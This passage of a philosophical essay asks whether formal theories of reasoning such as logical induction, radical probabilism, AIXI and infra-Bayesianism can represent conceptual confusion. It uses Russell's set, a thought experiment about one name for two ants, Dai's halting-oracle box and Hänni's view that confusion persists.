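Meanwhile, a program called a deductive process proves theorems and adds them to a list of established sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for sentences long before the program proves them.

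A trader is a strategy for placing orders in response to the prices so far. It must be efficient, meaning the time needed to compute its strategy for day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny price change never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

We value a trader's holdings in every world consistent with the sentences on the list so far. A "world" is any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not", so it can contain impossibilities that the process hasn't ruled out yet. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth in these worlds never falls below some fixed amount but rises without limit over time. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it.

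Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process lists the sentence on day 10.

| After day | Total spent | Lowest possible value of the shares | Lowest net worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $10 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

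Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove, without knowing what the sentences mean. Suppose the process proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spent $5, and the shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

An ordinary Dutch book argument would be too strict here, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem can take money from anyone who doesn't. The logical induction criterion only requires that traders with limited computing time can't exploit the reasoner.

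### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices like this exist by giving an algorithm for them:

1. List all the efficient traders, and let only the first n of them trade on day n.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any order that could take a copy over its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one trading firm, multiplying the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). For example, the firm places 1/32 of the orders of the third trader's $2 copy.
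4. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's orders can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The last step works because the firm's orders change continuously with price. Suppose the firm wants to buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. It would buy at 50 cents and sell at 70 cents, so the algorithm chooses 60 cents, where the firm wouldn't trade. If the firm wants to buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at or very near $1, where a buyer can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once.

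The firm's total gains therefore stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. If some efficient trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the firm, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. The other copies couldn't cancel this out, because their combined losses never exceed $2 after scaling. This would contradict the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

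The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable formula can give, for every theorem, a deadline by which its price will be close to $1.

### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The final prices also obey the probability axioms, with theorems at 1 and sentences that the theory refutes at 0.

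A logical inductor can become confident in a claim long before the claim is proved. Suppose somebody can quickly write down an endless series of true arithmetical claims whose proofs are enormously long. The price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear for millions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for increasingly distant digits.

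The final price of an undecidable sentence, one that the theory can neither prove nor refute, lies strictly between 0 and 1. A trader with $1 could buy one share of such a sentence when its price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1. If the price sank towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some remaining world. That would exploit the prices, so the price can't sink to 0. For a similar reason, it can't rise to 1.

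In logical induction, the final prices of an undecidable sentence and its negation sum to 1, as if the sentence had an unknown truth value. Field would instead have someone who thinks the sentence is indeterminate give credence 0 to both it and its negation.

Logical induction doesn't break down on sentences about its own prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower and sell if it were clearly higher. For large n, the price on that day gets so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it will fall on. Unlike the liar sentence, this one has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by calculating the price.

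All these results concern the long run. One could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore can't predict how a particular confused person will bet in a given week, although it might describe how a confusion ends.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss conceptual confusion. The next three subsections apply their definitions and theorems to cases of it, but the conclusions are not theirs.

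### An inconsistent concept

In naive set theory, for every condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. If this set exists, it is a member of itself if and only if it isn't, so logic alone refutes its existence.

Suppose first that a reasoner takes naive set theory for granted, as Frege did his axioms. The deductive process then lists "Russell's set exists" as a consequence of the axioms and, on day 500, its negation as a theorem of logic. From that day on, no world is consistent with the list, so there are no worlds in which to value traders' holdings. Only valuations from the first 499 days count, and no trader exploits the prices, whatever they are, because a finite number of trades can't produce an unlimited gain.

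The criterion now places no constraint on prices. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 3 cents forever would meet it, whereas real mathematicians who learned about Russell's set remained certain that 1 + 1 = 2. Even the prices before day 500 are unconstrained, because the criterion applies to a trader's whole history at once. The algorithm would still produce prices for the first 499 days, but after that its rule for keeping traders within their budgets has no worlds to check.

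We get a much better model if the reasoner doesn't assume the naive axioms. The deductive process can list only theorems of arithmetic and logic, leaving "is a member of" as a symbol with no axioms of its own. "Russell's set exists" is then an ordinary sentence whose price might be 90 cents before the process refutes it, but must go to $0 afterwards. The price of "1 + 1 = 2" still goes to $1.

Logical inductors also learn to recognize inconsistent theories before anyone derives a contradiction. If a program can quickly generate an endless series of inconsistent theories, the price of "theory n is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. A reasoner can also adopt Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard replacement for naive set theory, by conditioning on its axioms. There are infinitely many of them, but if the theory is consistent,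 the final price of the first n axioms taken together never falls below some fixed positive amount, however large n is. The prices after conditioning therefore again form a logical inductor.

Logical induction describes quite well how somebody gives up an inconsistent theory for a better one, but it describes the earlier confusion less well. A price of 90 cents for "Russell's set exists" looks the same as a price of 90 cents for a clear conjecture that turns out to be false.

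A related problem arises when a historian asks what would have followed if Frege had been right, and wants a more useful answer than "everything". Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example. In 1993, mathematicians could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves with a certain unusual property. The theorem has since been proved, so in classical logic anything follows from its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's conditional prices are likely to be reasonable while a proof is still far off, but they have no theorem guaranteeing this.

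### One name for two ants

The sentences in a logical inductor needn't be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could describe the bits in a webcam image. Suppose a webcam records Fred's colony while he turns the ants on their backs again, and the deductive process lists the results. Fred tests healthy Ant A (90% successes) on odd days and sick Ant B (10%) on even days. The language has only the name "Charley".

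Before the first trial, Fred's credence that Charley will succeed is 0.74. If "Charley succeeds today" costs 74 cents every day, a trader who buys on odd days gains 16 cents a day on average, and one who sells on even days gains 64 cents. The price therefore can't stay at 74 cents. If no efficient method predicts the results better, the price approaches 90 cents on odd days and 10 cents on even days.

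So the traders learn when the name is misleading, and the prices stop reflecting Fred's mistake. But no sentence about Ant A or Ant B ever gets a price. The prices match the credences of someone who thinks there is only one ant, which is strangely vigorous every other day. If the process never proves or refutes "Charley is healthy", the price of that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, as it does for any undecidable sentence.

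A defender could give the language some spare names that appear in no axioms at first. When Fred's sister shows him the two ants, the reasoner could condition on sentences such as "c₁ and c₂ are different ants" and "c₁ had the trials on odd days". The result would still be a logical inductor, so its prices would eventually be sensible. This is a better account of awareness growth than plain conditionalization offers, because the language can have the vocabulary for theories that nobody has thought of yet.

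It still doesn't capture Fred's own thinking. Before his sister spoke, the market had a price for "c₁ is healthy", but Fred had no such thought. His sister also supplies the sentences that link the spare names to the ants. The theory also gives little insight into the change itself. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

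### A sentence without meaning

A logical inductor assigns probabilities only to sentences in a language whose grammar is fixed in advance. If "tove" isn't in the vocabulary, a question about slithy toves can't come up. So the model can't represent a person who puzzles for years over a question that makes no sense.

We could add "tove" and "slithy" to a theory's vocabulary without adding any axioms about them. "All toves are slithy" would then be grammatical, but the theory could neither prove nor refute it. Its final price would be strictly between $0 and $1, perhaps 30 cents, with 70 cents for its negation. The final price of "Either all toves are slithy or they aren't all slithy" would be $1. If Carnap is right that there is nothing to have a credence in when a sentence is meaningless, these prices represent the wrong attitudes.

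The same thing happens to meaningful sentences that the theory can't decide, because the prices depend only on which sentences the process lists and how they are related. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm receives only information such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". Their framework also requires every basic sentence to be either true or false. A logical inductor is therefore like the visitor who overhears physicists discussing whether the ground state is degenerate. With enough practice, he could predict which sentences they will accept without knowing what any of them means.

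### Turning philosophical worries into criteria

Some researchers value logical induction mainly as an example of how to make a vague question exact, and the essay *My take on agent foundations* interprets the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work this way. We may worry that an artificial agent will fall into an "epistemic pit", a bad way of thinking that it never escapes. According to the essay, a reasoner avoids getting stuck forever if and only if it meets the logical induction criterion, because every permanent pit is a pattern that some trader could exploit forever. On this view, the slow algorithm matters only because it shows that the criterion can be met.

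If this is right, the criterion should catch at least some confusions. It catches Fred's, provided he keeps betting 74 cents on every trial, because a trader can take his money indefinitely. It wouldn't catch a confusion that never loses the reasoner money. Someone with Newton's concept of mass who only bets on slow-moving objects loses almost nothing, and nobody can win a bet about whether toves are slithy. The reasoner who takes naive set theory for granted is an even clearer problem, since he can meet the criterion while pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 3 cents forever. The essay's equivalence holds at best for reasoners who start from consistent assumptions.

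The essay also compares philosophy in general to fitting hypotheses to data. Our intuitions about a concept are like sparse, noisy data, and a proposed criterion is like a hypothesis. For logical uncertainty, the data are the requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues list, and their criterion fits most of them. On this view, part of not being confused by words is knowing which intuitions to take seriously.

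One commenter asks where the intuitions come from, since people have different ones and having good ones seems to be a large part of being good at philosophy. Another thinks philosophy is circular, because any theory rests on assumptions that somebody can challenge. These are fair objections to the general picture, but it fits the work on logical uncertainty well. Before that work, someone could reasonably have wanted a method that was computable, coherent in the limit and certain of every true generalization it had seen enough instances of. A proof showed that no such method exists, and people who had wanted all three properties became clearer about what they were asking for. Logical induction is a product of this kind of clarification but doesn't model it, because the researchers changed their question, while a logical inductor uses the same sentences throughout.

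### Rich traders and true models

Richard Ngo thinks whole models can be closer to or further from the truth, and has suggested that the money traders earn could measure this. In Fred's colony, a trader whose orders fit a model with two ants would get richer than one whose orders fit a model with a single ant of constant health. This gives some meaning to the idea that the first model is truer, without requiring either to be exactly right.

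Ngo points out that traders can interact strategically, which makes them more like agents than models. A trader's wealth also seems to measure how much it has corrected prices, which can differ from how true its model is. For example, a trader who knows the pattern of odd and even days gains an average of 40 cents a day while the price is 50 cents, and nothing once the prices are right. A second trader who arrives then with the same model would stay poor. A trader can also make money just by noticing that A is cheaper than "not not A", which doesn't require any model of the world.

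### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Abram Demski, who defended degrees of truth in the exchange with Ngo and Wentworth, has also defended radical probabilism, a view that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed. A radical probabilist must have coherent credences at any one time, but she needn't change them by conditionalizing on evidence. She may move to a completely different coherent set just by thinking. The main restriction is that each credence must eventually settle, since a bookmaker could profit forever from one that kept swinging back and forth.

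Logical induction also limits the changes in credence a reasoner can see coming, but it doesn't require the credences to be coherent on any given day. If traders could tell that further thought would raise a price from 30 cents to 70 cents, they would buy now and push it up. In the long run, today's price therefore matches the price the reasoner expects to set later.

This freedom helps in modeling thought experiments. A follower of Aristotle might have credence 0.9 that the falling body in Galileo's example is faster than the sliding one. She then works out how long each half of the ramp takes, and her credence falls to 0.5. She has observed nothing new to conditionalize on, but radical probabilism allows the change. It could also describe the people in Bascandziev's experiment who improved their answers about the moving train by thinking about how those answers were related.

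But neither theory explains where better ideas come from. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "invent" their theories by brute force, trying every efficient method of detecting patterns. Over time, they find new patterns in old data. This helps a little to explain how Einstein could use the old facts about Mercury, but not how he thought of general relativity.

Radical probabilism also gives Fred very little guidance. Suppose his algebra has somehow come to include "Ant A is healthy" and "Ant B is healthy". After one success by Ant A and one failure by Ant B, his cousin has credence 0.97 that Ant A is healthy and 0.31 that Ant B is. Fred is free to adopt her credences, but he would be just as coherent if he swapped the two numbers.

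## Can an agent without computational limits be confused?

People sometimes clear up a confusion just by thinking harder. Frege could have found the contradiction in his axioms without Russell's letter, and Galileo needed no new measurements to show what was wrong with Aristotle's concept of speed. So perhaps only agents with limited computing power can be confused. The argument goes like this:

1. A confused person has missed a consequence of her beliefs or has never thought of the right hypothesis.
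2. An agent with unlimited computing power sees every consequence of its beliefs.
3. It also considers every hypothesis.
4. It can therefore lack only evidence, and someone who lacks evidence about a clear question is uncertain rather than confused.

If this is right, we can't blame credence functions for failing to represent confusion, because the ideal agents they describe are never confused.

The best-known theory of an agent without computational limits is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It starts from a universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s to cover everything a computer program could generate. The prior weights each program by the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. That chance is about one in a million for any particular 20-bit program and one in a billion for any particular 30-bit program, so simpler hypotheses, which have shorter programs, start with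 more credence. AIXI conditionalizes on its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### Computation, information and language

An agent can be limited in how much it can calculate, in what it can observe, or in which hypotheses it can express.

| Limit | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Frege hasn't derived the contradiction from his axioms | More thinking |
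| Information | Fred sees one ant at a time and can't tell which it is | Paint marks on the ants |
| Language | The Florentines have only the term "degree of heat" | Separate ideas of temperature and amount of heat |

Step 3 of the argument assumes that the agent can express every hypothesis, which doesn't follow from its having unlimited computing power.

### Fred with unlimited computing power

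Suppose Fred turns an ant on its back 20 times, each time picking at random between healthy Ant A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and sick Ant B, which succeeds 10% of the time. A comment on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests that when data look complicated, people suspect they have conflated two variables and look for a way to separate them that makes each one simple. We can check whether this would help Fred by adding up the average surprise of his results, in bits.

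| Hypothesis | Average surprise over 20 trials |
| --- | --- |
| One ant that succeeds half the time | 20 bits |
| Two ants, and Fred can see which is which | 9.4 bits |
| Two ants, and he can't see which is which | 20 bits |

If Fred can tell the ants apart, the results are much less surprising on the hypothesis that Charley is really two ants. If he can't, each trial has a 50% chance of success whether there are two ants or one, so the results are never evidence that there are two. More computing power wouldn't change these probabilities.

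An agent with a universal prior would do no better with the same observations. If describing a second ant takes 10 extra bits, the agent's credence that there are two ants stays at about 0.001, no matter how many trials it watches. It is nearly certain of something false, even though it has made no mistake in its calculations.

Whether this agent is confused depends on the account of confusion. Millikan would call its concept of the ant equivocal, because one variable in its main hypothesis gets its information from two ants. But the agent also has the hypothesis that there are two ants. If somebody paints a mark on one of them, the agent can raise its credence in that hypothesis by conditionalizing. The hypothesis already specifies what each past trial implies about Ant A and Ant B. So an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete list of hypotheses could still end up in Fred's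 position, but it could correct the mistake much more easily.

### A reasoner in the wrong universe

John Wentworth's Game of Life reasoner has no such list. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The reasoner believes it lives in this grid and tries to maximize something like the number of gliders, but its observations come from a sensor in an office.

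Suppose the sensor is a webcam facing a white wall. The reasoner takes each bright pixel for a live cell and allows a 1% chance of misreading a pixel. A live cell with eight live neighbours dies, so a solid block of live cells can't stay solid. The reasoner must conclude that it has misread at least one pixel in every three-by-three square in every two consecutive frames. It can calculate exactly which combinations of cells and misreadings are most probable, and its credences obey the probability axioms.

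Wentworth calls this agent very confused, meaning that its predictions are often wrong. It is also confused in its concepts, because no glider exists for its thoughts about gliders to track. More computing power wouldn't help, since its calculations are already perfect, and neither would more webcam data, since all its hypotheses are about the grid. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the agent doesn't satisfy step 3, but this means that the argument depends mostly on the list of hypotheses, not on the computing power.

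Good predictions wouldn't prove that an agent has the right concepts either. The two agents in *Natural Latents* can make the same predictions with different hidden variables. For example, one agent might think a coin has a fixed bias and start with every bias equally likely. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, its credence in heads on the next toss is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 0.67. Another agent could apply that formula directly, without a variable for the bias. They would always make the same predictions, but only the first can think about the bias.

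### Can a Bayesian discover that its prior is wrong?

AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so it wouldn't get stuck in the Game of Life. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, thinks it still leaves out some hypotheses. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens selling black boxes that they say solve the halting problem, at a rate of one question an hour. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The aliens provide a free sample but won't let anyone open it. Scientists test the box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong.

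A person might gradually come to believe the aliens, but AIXI can't. Its universal prior covers only computable worlds, so it has credence 0 that the box works as advertised, and conditionalization can't raise a credence from 0. Dai (2010), in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, concludes that such an agent could never realize that its prior is wrong. One commenter asked what it would mean for a Bayesian to realize this, given that the prior fixes how it changes its mind. Another answered that a prior is wrong if it gives no weight to the way things are.

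AIXI could instead believe that the box is a fake, such as a machine that looks for a proof that the program will stop and checks every proof up to some enormous length. A tester who guessed which proof system the fake used could expose it by asking about a program that searches the same proofs for one showing that the program itself will stop. If the program finds such a proof, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. If the system proves only truths, the program does stop, but the fake can't find a proof of this and gives the wrong answer. If the box passes the test, AIXI can move on to a more powerful fake, and it can keep doing this forever without considering that the box might be real.

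Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that we should think of AIXI as containing every computable way of predicting the world, including the human way. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that theories of rational agents face, supports this with a mathematical result. If a person's way of predicting fits into a program of 1,000 bits, AIXI's total surprise will never exceed that person's by more than 1,000 bits, even over billions of observations. So AIXI can learn to predict the box about as well as we can. But a commenter on Dai's essay observed that working out what a human would say about the box is different from believing it.

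Dai also denies that AIXI would always do as well as a human. In his example, a sequence consists entirely of 1s except at positions given by certain busy beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to calculate, and a correct bet on 0 pays very well. AIXI wastes bets on positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the position of the last 0, and misses the actual 0s, whose positions would take too many extra bits to specify. A person who knows the rule doesn't waste those bets. One objector replied that knowing the rule gives the person an unfair advantage, and that AIXI would still do better across the whole range of possible worlds. Another commenter conceded that Dai was right. The usual argument for AIXI is that it eventually matches any computable rival, even one with a head start, but this is guaranteed only in computable worlds.

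A richer language for hypotheses wouldn't solve the problem. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applies Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If the agent considers exactly the hypotheses that can be stated in such a language, none of them describes a device that identifies the language's true sentences. The agent therefore gives such a device credence 0, whereas we would give it a small positive credence.

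In a discussion of Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), Abram Demski accepted that human reasoning about uncomputable things appears somewhere in Solomonoff's prior. He added that this doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior, because some uncomputable priors contain everything it does. A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* defended AIXI on related grounds, arguing that if every formal system has a gap, having one is no reason to reject a particular system.

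### A gap that the agent can't notice

AIXI doesn't seem confused about the box. It hasn't mistaken two things for one, and its question about what the box will answer next is clear. It is unaware of a hypothesis, like a person who has never heard of general relativity. Unlike that person, AIXI can't learn of the missing hypothesis from someone else. If Fred's sister tells him there are two ants, he can form an idea of each. If she tells AIXI that the box is real, it treats her sentence as one more observation to explain with computable hypotheses.

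People may have blind spots like this too. One commenter on Dai's essay calls them "self-shadowing", because a mind that has one can't detect it. Dai thinks there is a reasonable chance that humans have none, because one general ability to philosophize might overcome them all. Someone else suggested that we use so many unrelated rules of thumb that they never all fail at once. Both ideas are plausible, but by definition we couldn't check whether a self-shadowing blind spot remained.

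Dai returned to this ability in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which describes philosophy as what we do when we try to answer confusing questions, or questions we have no established method for answering. When people face a situation unlike any they have learned from, they can sometimes feel confused instead of confidently applying their old habits. One of Dai's examples is whether we should extend moral concern to insects. Philosophical reasoning is then a painfully slow way to make progress, but it may work for any kind of problem.

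On this view, feeling confused is a useful skill. AIXI seems to lack it because it can respond to any possible observation by conditionalizing. An observation can be improbable under the universal prior, but that gives AIXI no reason to doubt the prior. An agent that never feels confused may therefore be less able to correct itself than one that does.

### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he could be playing. Emmy is trying to understand the real world. She is part of it, so she must be smaller than it is. A fully detailed model of the world wouldn't fit in her head, because it would have to include a complete model of Emmy, with that same model inside her head.

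Emmy might still know the exact laws of physics and how the universe began, because these could have a short description. But she couldn't work out most of their consequences. In Bayesian theory, a hypothesis has to give each observation a definite probability, so she couldn't tell how much her observations supported this description of the universe. A logical inductor can assign credences to unproved consequences, but it too needs far more computing power than Emmy has.

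Theorists call a learning problem realizable if the agent gives the truth at least some credence at the start. *Embedded Agency* lists what can go wrong otherwise, including badly calibrated probabilities, poor estimates of hidden variables and credences that swing back and forth forever. Fred's credences swing in this way. He considers only two hypotheses, that Charley is healthy and that Charley is sick, and each extra success or failure changes his odds by a factor of 9. If he tests his two ants in random order, one kind of result will typically outnumber the other by about 10 after 100 trials. This makes him certain of one hypothesis, at odds of around a billion to one or more. If he keeps going, he will eventually become just as certain of the other, and then change his mind again.

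Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI, developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism partly for agents whose prior leaves out the truth. It replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the agent is guaranteed at least that expected utility if the real environment is in the set. For example, Fred could suppose only that trials on the left of the colony succeed at least 80% of the time. A ticket that pays $1 if the next trial there succeeds would be worth at least 80 cents to him, even if he didn't know why those trials succeed and had no view about trials on the right. He can bet sensibly without understanding his colony, although he still needs to notice that left and right matter.

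AIXI is an idealization that nobody expects to run. *Embedded Agency* points out that theorists often learn a lot from models they can't run, but only if those models resemble the thing they want to understand. Unlike AIXI, real agents have to choose how to simplify the world. They use high-level concepts such as "table" and "chair", which group together an enormous number of different arrangements of atoms. Grouping things isn't confusion in itself, since Fred's sister can talk about "the ants" without mistaking two for one. But an agent that has to simplify the world can do it badly.

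### Will confusion ever go away?

Kaarel Hänni argues in *confusion isn't going away* that minds will probably always be confused about much of what interests them. We become less confused about any particular question, but our interests grow with our understanding, and we are drawn to questions we haven't worked out yet. If we weren't still confused about a theorem we were trying to prove, for example, we would probably have proved it already. Mathematics and technology also endlessly supply new things to be confused about.

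Hänni pictures understanding as a blob expanding in a space with very many dimensions. We securely understand what is deep inside it and are confused about what is near its surface. We can work this out for a cube 10 cells wide.

| Dimensions | Share of cells that don't touch the surface |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

So nearly every cell in a high-dimensional blob is close to the edge, even though any given cell ends up deep inside as the blob grows. But most cells stay close to the edge only if the number of dimensions grows too. If the 100-dimensional cube were 1,000 cells wide, 82% of its cells would not be on the surface. Hänni says the picture is mainly meant to state the question, not to argue for an answer.

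These points apply to any mind that still has theorems to prove, but AIXI sees every consequence of its beliefs. They also rely on a broad sense of "confusion", since someone who hasn't yet proved a theorem may still understand it. Hänni admits to not distinguishing kinds of confusion.

One could try to reorganize thought so that all confusion became uncertainty, expressed as probabilities in a perfectly clear language. Hänni expects this to fail because being confused is probably useful in several ways. Concepts work partly like tools that we can put to new uses, and it helps if their meanings can change.

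In 1545, for example, Gerolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 40. He found 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, although no number he recognized had a negative square. If he had fixed the meaning of "number" in advance, he would have given credence 0 to the existence of a solution and stopped looking. Mathematicians calculated with such numbers long before they could explain clearly what the numbers were.

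A defender of clear languages could say that Cardano was uncertain whether "number" should cover these cases, but Cardano couldn't have listed the possible meanings, because nobody had yet worked out what the cases were. Hänni also predicts that an advanced mind forced to use a clear language would rebuild other kinds of confused thinking inside that language. This could happen even in the Game of Life, where the rules for each cell are completely clear, because people have built working computers out of its cells, and such a computer can run a muddled program. Hänni accepts that probabilities for clear statements are very useful, for example in prediction markets.

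### The ideal Bayesian as a standard

Even if no real agent can be an ideal Bayesian, we might use one as a standard for judging how well real agents think. Richard Ngo criticizes this view in *Against strong bayesianism*. He compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a table. In Ngo's version, the table contains the best action for every possible series of inputs over the next million years. With one yes-or-no input per second, the first minute alone would require over a billion billion rows. Blockhead would behave like a superintelligent agent, but we wouldn't learn how to think by studying it, because it only looks things up. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian isn't thinking either, because it simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't fit its observations.

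Ngo adds a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore old evidence, because an ideal Bayesian has already taken it into account. She also proposes to consider as many sceptical hypotheses as she can, calculate her credences to many decimal places, and stop testing her ideas by making predictions. Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, has to talk her out of each proposal. Ngo concludes that useful advice, such as starting from base rates, should be judged on its own merits.

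Commenters defended the ideal by comparing it to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of that heat into work. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, but a car designer should know this limit. Physicists also learn about real gases from theories of infinitely many particles. Ngo's argument that we can't learn much about a process from its ideal limit seems to count against these theories too. He replied that it is hard to say in general which idealizations are useful, and easy to overestimate a theory because we can prove things about it.

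The comparison with engines works well for the patient waiting for her test result, because Bayes' theorem gives the credence she ought to have and we can measure how far her guess is from it. It works less well for confusion. A Carnot engine turns heat into work, as a car engine does, only more efficiently, but an ideal Bayesian never does what Fred has to do when he replaces one concept with two. Another commenter asked how a Bayesian would realize that small updates were no longer working and that it needed a completely new framework. Somebody answered that an ideal Bayesian never needs a new framework because it gives every hypothesis some credence from the start. This may be true of the ideal, but it gives Fred no standard for finding the hypothesis he is missing.

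The ideal can still help an onlooker explain what has gone wrong. Ngo quotes Yudkowsky's claim that probability theory can explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation to Bayesian reasoning. This seems right for Fred's swings between certainties. His sister can see that he gives no credence to there being two ants, and she can calculate how his odds will move. But she mentions both ants in her explanation, so Fred couldn't have given it while he was confused.
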